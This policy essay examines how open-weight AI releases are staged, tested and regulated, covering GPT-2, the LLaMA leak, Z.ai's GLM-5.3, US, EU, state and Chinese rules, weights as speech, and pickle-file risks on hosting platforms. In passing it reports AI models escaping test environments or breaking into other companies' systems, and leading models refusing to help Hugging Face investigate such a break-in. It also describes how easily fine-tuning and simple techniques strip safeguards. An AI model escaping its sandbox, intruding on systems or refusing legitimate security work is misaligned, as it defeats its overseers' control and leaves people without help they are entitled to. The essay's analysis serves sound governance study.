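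A reassuring result also becomes less reliable over time, as attackers' methods improve. OpenAI's tests measured what its researchers could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Finding out how dangerous the model is today would require attacking it again with current methods.

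## Releasing in stages and to approved users first

When a developer's own tests leave doubt about how dangerous a model is, the developer can let some people use it before publishing the weights, then let more people use it if nothing goes wrong. Developers call this staged release. It is a form of gatekeeping as long as a bad result at one stage can stop the next.

### The steps from closed to open

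Thinking Machines suggests first giving security experts access to the model on the developer's own servers, so they can find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Fasano and colleagues write that the organizations it approved found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

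The developer can then open the service to the public while continuing to monitor it. It can go further by offering hosted fine-tuning, where customers train their own version of the model but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that it provides most of the benefits of openness. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more serious misuse than ordinary access, but the company can monitor customers and cut them off. With a gated download, the developer instead sends the weights to applicants it approves.

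| Step | What the developer can learn | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted defenders | Which flaws the model finds, and how experts think others might misuse it | Almost everything, by closing a few accounts |
| Public access through its servers | What ordinary users and abusers try, and where the filters fail | It can change the model, tighten the filters or close accounts |
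| Hosted fine-tuning | How people alter the model, and how easily the safeguards come off | It can delete altered versions and close accounts |
| Gated download | Who applied and why, but little about what they do afterwards | It can refuse new applicants, but existing copies remain |
| Open weights | Whatever users and researchers report | It can only publish a corrected version |

The developer loses most of its control once approved users download the weights, even if there are only a few hundred of them. In return, those users can do research that is impossible without the weights. Thinking Machines points out that examining open weights directly showed researchers how shallow trained refusals are.

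Thinking Machines does not think every model should reach the last step, but it has not yet said what evidence should allow a model to move up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. It notes that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing news stories, on February 14, 2019. The company was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on November 5.

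Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with four outside research groups. On the forums, it found some discussion of misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the model had written. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, which suggested that the last release would add little danger. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's writing about 95% of the time, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

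The nine-month staged release produced useful research, but it doesn't prove that staging prevented harm. GPT-2 often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, so it may have been too weak to be much use to a propagandist. Watching public forums would also have missed anyone working in private.

OpenAI couldn't have kept the full 1.5-billion-weight model to itself for much longer. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released it, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own copy, which they estimated had taken about $50,000 of computing.

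### How LLaMA leaked

Meta tried a gated download with LLaMA, a family of language models it announced on February 24, 2023. The largest model had 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, governments, nonprofits and companies could apply for the files, and Meta decided case by case. The license prohibited commercial use.

About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People passed the files directly between computers, so Meta could not stop the copying by shutting down a single site. Meta asked some websites to remove copies and continued to approve researchers. Within weeks, a hobbyist had written a program that ran the smaller models on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of misuse. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July under a license that allowed most commercial use.

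Meta's vetting could establish that an applicant was a real researcher, but it couldn't ensure that every recipient would guard the files, and one leak was enough to make them public. If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 10 recipients and 63% with 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A gated download can stay closed for a while if the group is small, but a developer that wants thousands of researchers to have the files should expect a leak. If it isn't willing to publish the weights, it should keep them on its own servers.

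### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company had built the model by giving GLM-5.2, its June model, more reinforcement learning, including tasks in finding software flaws. Z.ai acknowledged in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

In an announcement quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", meaning that the same skills help defenders and attackers. The company said selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings first. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai also planned to strengthen its safeguards during the delay and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

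The table compares Z.ai's figures for the new model with those for its predecessor and two leading closed models. Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use, is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger known flaws in 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: develop attacks on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
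| ExploitGym: attacks completed out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models at triggering known flaws, which CyberGym tests, but well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, which ExploitGym tests. The Italian technology company noze (2026) cautions in *GLM-5.3* that CyberGym does not measure whether a model can find new flaws. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym times for how fast each model runs, so the six-hour limit is not actual elapsed time.

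Z.ai also opened a public register of flaws that its GLM models had helped to find. On August 18 it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of critical or high severity. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the findings and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, presumably while the projects' maintainers worked on fixes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), reports that Z.ai announced the public download of GLM-5.3 on the evening of August 28. A later article by noze dates the files to August 25. Anyone may run, alter or sell the model, except that a company earning more than $10 billion a year must pass a security review before offering it to others as a service. Z.ai decides what the review involves.

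The license does little for security, because companies of that size usually have staff to deal with abuse and a criminal can ignore a license. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's license prohibited it. Z.ai's clause probably does more to protect its business from the largest cloud companies.

The delay also seems to have covered only the larger of two models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai had released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the main model's weights were still due. Flash has an ordinary open-source license without the security clause. By September 2 it had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as the main model.

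### What came of the two weeks

Z.ai doesn't appear to have published what the security evaluation found. The model card describes in detail how the company ran its benchmarks but doesn't mention the evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners found a serious problem, whether Z.ai fixed it, or what result would have further delayed the release of the weights.

Tests of the published model suggest that its safeguards were weak. The security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks. Pogorelec reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Z.ai wanted the model to help with authorized security testing, so the lack of refusals alone doesn't show that the safeguards were weak. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, and that the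 same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site that uses AI agents to write its articles, summarizes two other findings by Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly found that people were already sharing versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards by late September, and that Flash had assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. If the Chrome finding is correct, Z.ai delayed one model because of its cyber ability while releasing another that could already build serious attacks.

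Restricting sensitive functions to verified users can work on Z.ai's own servers. After publication, it can work only if the weights lack those abilities, but Irregular's results suggest that they have them. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed attack that used GLM-5.3, although victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. But nine days after its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around that model's restrictions.

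It is also unclear how much patching followed. The count of 53 disclosed flaws dates from four days into the delay, and some of the undisclosed ones may already have had patches by then.

### How much a delay can help

A delay is most useful when defenders know what to fix and can finish before it ends. With GLM-5.3, defenders knew what to fix because the partners had produced a long list of specific flaws. The list averaged about four serious flaws per project, which seems manageable in two weeks.

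But maintainers were already overloaded. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in April on the mailing list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "our processes are bursting at the seams". Those projects allow up to 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Dahlman (2026) notes in the same thread that the security lists allow only 14 days of secrecy. Z.ai's delay matched the 14-day period, but many of its findings probably needed the 90-day one.

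AI tools also produce many reports that don't matter. noze cites an experiment by CyberGym's creators in which AI agents caused 759 crashes in updated software. People examined the crashes and found only 9 previously unknown flaws. Once a project has written a patch, users still need to install it, and attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong with the old version.

The defenders' head start was longer than the two weeks. Z.ai's register already held more than 2,400 findings on the day of the announcement, so the partners must have started earlier. Much of the defensive benefit probably came from this private work, which Z.ai could have done without a public delay.

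A 90-day delay would have given maintainers more time, but it would have lasted until November 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, according to Raschka's comparison of open-weight models, so Z.ai would probably have lost customers to Moonshot AI while its own delay protected less and less. A sensible compromise would have been to wait until maintainers had fixed the worst flaws in the most widely used programs, but to announce a latest release date in advance. Z.ai could then have released early if the repairs went well, and maintainers would have known how long they had.

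Delaying a release helps much less when nobody can fix the problem before the delay ends. No patch could protect the public from fake news written by GPT-2, so delaying its release mainly gave researchers time to study the model.

### Publicity and unequal access

Saying that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. Many researchers accused OpenAI of using such a warning to promote GPT-2, and Z.ai invited the same suspicion by announcing its delay alongside scores that rivaled those of Anthropic's restricted model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may be exaggerated. It cites a July test by the US and British governments' AI institutes in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while closed models with their safeguards off did so on an average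 of 20.

GLM-5.3 was considerably better at such attacks than Kimi K3, though, scoring 54.4% to 32.2% on Z.ai's version of the test. The later findings by Irregular and Anthropic also suggest that there was reason to worry. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He saw it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing risk more carefully. He is not entirely independent, because Concordia AI later worked with Z.ai on the framework by Tse and colleagues that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones.

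Z.ai may have wanted both safety and publicity, but its motives matter less than what it did with the time. It could have answered the criticism most easily by publishing even a short summary of the evaluation, without details that would help attackers.

A more practical objection is that vetting favors organizations the developer already knows. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several established Chinese security companies among Z.ai's partners. One company, Clouditera Security, had submitted 56% of the findings in the register. A small foreign software project would have had much less chance of early access. Governments that choose early users may also favor organizations they already know.

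Z.ai makes the same objection to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also need advanced defensive tools. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test, leading American models refused to help it investigate, so it used GLM-5.2. Z.ai's own restrictions lasted only two weeks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date to stop vetting users of their most capable cyber models.

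Giving many more people early access would help smaller defenders but also make it more likely that an attacker gets the model. Z.ai's program for open-source maintainers is a reasonable way around this tradeoff. Maintainers can ask to have a GLM model scan their code and report the flaws, without using the model themselves. Z.ai then only has to confirm that an applicant maintains the project, which is much easier than judging whether a stranger will misuse the model.

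## Government review and licensing of releases

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3 and who could see it first. A government could take over those decisions by reviewing models before release, or by requiring developers to get a license to publish weights. The United States and the European Union have not gone as far as licensing. China has proposed licenses for some AI exports, with easier terms for open-source releases.

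### The American review and its exemption for open weights

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public release may come after that.

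The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for publishing a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, and that Trump declined to sign that version because of concerns about innovation. The firm also warns that officials might use the review to extract concessions from developers.

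The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at weapons-related biology would not qualify. CAISI does test some models for biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements.

On August 4, officials showed a group of companies the framework that puts the order into practice. They did not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Sources told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, but does not clearly define the last two (*Scoop*, 2026). It also reportedly says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption.

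The June order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models, so officials could presumably drop the exemption without a new order. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that they told companies at the August meeting they were considering it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

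If the reports are right, the exemption gives companies an odd incentive to publish their weights. A company whose model is unusually good at hacking would face pressure to accept a month of review if it kept the model closed, but could avoid the review by publishing the weights, even though publication can't be reversed.

Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption for a different reason. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The secrecy of the rules makes this worse, because a small developer can't tell whether it could submit a model voluntarily. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER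 Act, wants a civilian agency to do the reviews in public.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

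The published deadlines don't mention open weights. Because the commitments apply to companies, they could cover open-weight models from signatories such as OpenAI and Meta. But the controls seem to have a different purpose. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can enforce such controls on its own computers but not on those of people who download the weights. An auditor could also approve the controls without considering what an attacker might do with the weights.

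Another gap is that the six signatories include neither Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model on December 1, nor any Chinese developer.

### The European Union's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 waives only the documentation requirement for open-source models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

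Publishing the weights is not enough by itself. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude licenses that forbid commercial use or impose extra conditions on very large users. GLM-5.3 might be excluded because its license has a security-review clause for very large companies. GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause and would be more likely to qualify.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that it could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. Two open-weight models from 2024 show how this works:

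| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat the Llama model on many tests with less than a tenth of the computing, because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion weights at a time. A threshold based on computing can therefore miss a capable, efficiently trained model. The Commission can correct this by designating a model below the threshold, taking into account its abilities and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

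Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. They must also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. They don't need permission to release it, but since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall could remove the official copies from hosting platforms, but all other copies would remain.

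The Act does little to regulate modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so people who do this will almost never reach the threshold.

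### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers open-weight developers. It has no open-source exemption, and its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers must publish a report on each such model before or when they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework.

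Whether the law applies therefore depends more on a model's size than on its openness. Meta or OpenAI would have duties if it published a large enough model. Llama 3.1 405B would have been too small, and DeepSeek-V3 used about one-thirtieth of the computation needed to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, according to an article in Lawfare. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

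These laws focus on disclosure, reporting and auditing, so a developer that publishes a dangerous model after accurately describing the danger may have complied with most of them. But a required safety framework could restrict releases if the developer commits in it to withholding weights above a certain level of risk, because California can penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

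### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, so China's decisions about such models matter more than any other country's. Since 2023, China has required many companies to register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the Chinese public. Those rules apply to services, and the tests they require mostly cover forbidden content, so they don't check whether published weights would help a foreign attacker.

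On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

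The exemption protects weights that are already public. It is less clear what happens when a developer first publishes a powerful model, which is when screening matters. The offer of simplified licensing suggests that some open-source releases would need a license. If so, Chinese officials could delay or refuse a release by Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which no American or European official can do. They might use that power to protect China's technological lead, with little attention to safety.

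So far the draft has not stopped open releases. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, nearly three weeks after the proposal. But ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it reach open weights? | Can officials stop a release? |
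|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | No | Reportedly not | No |
| White House Accord | No | Unclear, and only six companies signed | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with the fullest duties for systemic-risk models | No advance approval, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| State laws | Yes, with New York and Illinois starting in January 2027 | California's does if the model is large enough, and the other two are similar | No |
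| China's draft export list | Not yet final | Models already public are exempt | Possibly, by refusing a license |

### Whether an American review should include open weights

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the technology industry that banning all open models would be a terrible idea. But in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he argues that the industry's campaign against a ban went too far by also winning an exemption from review. He reasons that a developer's business decision to publish weights has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

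MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy finds it absurd that the newer version should go untested for the same fault because people can download it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model, also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

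Critics reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, by fine-tuning the models or by training another model on their answers. This is his weakest argument, because only the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts. A better answer is that reviewers can fine-tune the model themselves and judge what it can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

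MacCarthy also accepts that a mandatory review would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that failed. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate users, since bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that most people get models through hosting platforms such as Hugging Face or large cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model onto obscure sites, where fewer people would find it.

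That would probably deter casual users, as it does with other illegal material. It would do much less to stop a capable criminal group, which needs only one copy. Meta's LLaMA spread directly between users' computers in 2023, and ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform, would be hard for an American court to control.

The more serious objection is that a national review or licensing requirement binds only that nation's developers. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and startups can't build leading models themselves, so they will adapt open ones. If the United States shuts down its open-weight developers, these users will turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress will probably not slow.

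Current rankings support this objection. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure of general ability, so blocking Ergo would have kept few new abilities out of circulation. The objection would be weaker if an American company were about to publish the world's best open-weight model.

Industry has also defended open models on security grounds. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) says open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, while reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". By the time ComplexDiscovery covered the letter, 77 companies and organizations had signed it, asking the US government to avoid broad or premature restrictions. Many signatories benefit commercially from free models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. It is a good argument against banning open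 models as a class, but a much weaker one against testing the few near the frontier.

To address the problem of foreign developers, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He wants the United States to let models into its market only if they meet its safety rules, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. This could influence companies that want American customers, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away and earns its money in China. Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

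### What export controls can reach

Export controls require a license to send certain goods or information abroad. They can also apply inside the United States, because American rules often treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export.

The United States used this power against a closed model on June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, wherever that person was. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

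Such an order would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights, because the company could no longer have cut off access to the model. American export rules also generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration followed the same principle in January 2025, when it issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

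What export controls can do therefore depends mostly on when they are applied. Before a model's weights are published, the government could require a license to post them online, treating the posting as an export because foreigners can download them. An article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check every user's identity, "destroying the core of open access", and that Americans who wanted to misuse the model could still get it.

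Khawam argues that export controls still work at certain chokepoints after a model is published. Advanced chips are the clearest one, because the largest models need expensive hardware and its makers are easy to identify. Limiting a foreign developer's access to chips could also slow its next model. The government can restrict cloud services, technical help and later versions that remain private, but it can't do much about a model small enough to run on a gaming computer.

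Sanctions would pressure the developer itself. ComplexDiscovery reports that US Treasury officials threatened them during the July dispute over Moonshot AI. Sanctions could stop American companies from paying Moonshot AI for services, but many users of its weights never pay it anything. Sanctions law also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films, and nobody has settled whether weights qualify.

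### Whether weights are speech

A mandatory American license would face a constitutional challenge. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, as the judge in the *Progressive* case acknowledged even while imposing one. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

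The legality of a licensing requirement depends largely on whether weights count as speech. If they don't, the government mainly needs a law that authorizes the license. If they do, but the license targets how the weights function rather than what they express, courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict no more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy because it requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it.

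The closest precedents come from the 1990s export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department required a license and refused to grant one. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that his source code was speech because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and lacked proper safeguards.

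The *Bernstein* decision is not binding, though. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and the government settled before they could rule, according to Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

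In a third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech. It still upheld an order against distributing the program, because the order targeted what the code did.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that weights are much further from speech than source code is. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers and understand an author's idea, as a programmer can with source code, and the main use of those numbers is to make a computer do something. The panel in *Bernstein* had made a similar distinction by declining to rule on object code, the machine-readable version of a program.

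People can learn scientific information by studying weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech. In an example Rozenshtein takes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, taking a padlock apart is an excellent way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, for example, and a restriction that kept people from using models at all might violate the users' rights.

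An essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a "clear claim" to count as pure speech and receive the protection of strict scrutiny. It describes them as models of expressive activity, since developers make them from enormous amounts of human writing and they produce more of it. The essay concedes that the point is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems.

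The argument about readability seems stronger for the weights themselves. But a court might focus instead on the government's reason for restricting them. Officials who block a model because it can break into computers are regulating a tool, but blocking one because it explains how to grow a virus targets what it tells people, which looks much more like censorship. If a single license covered both dangers, a court might therefore uphold it for one and strike it down for the other.

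Other scholars are also divided. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech case against SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "quite weak". Its co-writers share this view but disagree about whether the bill was a good idea.

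Foreign companies operating abroad, including Chinese AI developers, generally can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If model weights are speech, an American researcher who wanted to download the Chinese model Kimi might rely on that case.

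State disclosure laws raise a milder version of the problem. Requiring a company to publish a safety framework compels it to speak, but courts are often more lenient when the government asks only for factual information about a product.

### The safeguards a license would need

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. Including them would be sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after developers had come to rely on it.

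The standard model comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so, and the state convicted him even though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law doesn't protect it.
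- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and have a fixed limit.
- The court must decide promptly.

The Court gave some idea of what "promptly" means in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), when it allowed customs officers to hold allegedly obscene imports if the government went to court within 14 days and the court ruled within another 60. On that schedule, an open-weight model could wait up to 74 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, so even a lawful review could more than double its lag. A developer with a harmless model would need a much faster answer, which is a good reason to require court proceedings only when officials want to block a release.

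Licensing of model releases may not need the full safeguards required when officials judge the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit system for large park events even though it lacked those safeguards, because the city wasn't judging what people would say. Officials still needed clear standards, and applicants needed a way to challenge a refusal in court. A license based only on a model's hacking ability might qualify for this easier treatment, but one based on its answers about biology probably wouldn't.

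The current federal framework would be a poor basis for either kind of license. Its tests are classified and its main terms reportedly have no clear definition, so a developer would find it very hard to prove that officials had applied them wrongly. A judge can examine secret evidence in private, but the developer also needs to know the rule before it spends heavily on training. The government could keep the test questions secret but publish the abilities it is testing for, the score that would block a release and the deadline for a decision. The developer could release the model if officials missed that deadline.

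## What hosting platforms check, and what gets through

The United States and the European Union don't require official approval before an open-weight model is released, so a model may face no outside check until someone uploads it to a hosting platform. Almost anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model. Software scans the files for malicious code, but a person usually looks at the model only after someone complains.

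### Scanning for malicious code

Weights are only numbers, but for years most developers stored them in pickle, a file format from the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding data in a computer's memory. One kind of instruction can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can add one that installs a virus or hands over control of the machine. The model may still work normally, giving the user no reason to be suspicious.

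Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file lists the names and sizes of its blocks of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It has no place for an instruction to run a program. Since 2025, PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, has also rejected most pickle instructions unless the user turns the protection off.

However, Andreas Kellas and colleagues, who built a safer pickle loader called PickleBall, found in 2025 that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Some models also come with Python programs that users must run to make them work, and these programs can do harm whatever format the weights are in.

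Hugging Face checks uploads with antivirus software and lists the functions each pickle file would call. Several security companies also scan the files. When a scanner finds a problem, the site generally displays a warning and leaves the file available. By April 2025 one of them, Protect AI, had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious features in about 51,700 models, or roughly 3.7%. Many of those were probably harmless, because legitimate models sometimes call unusual functions.

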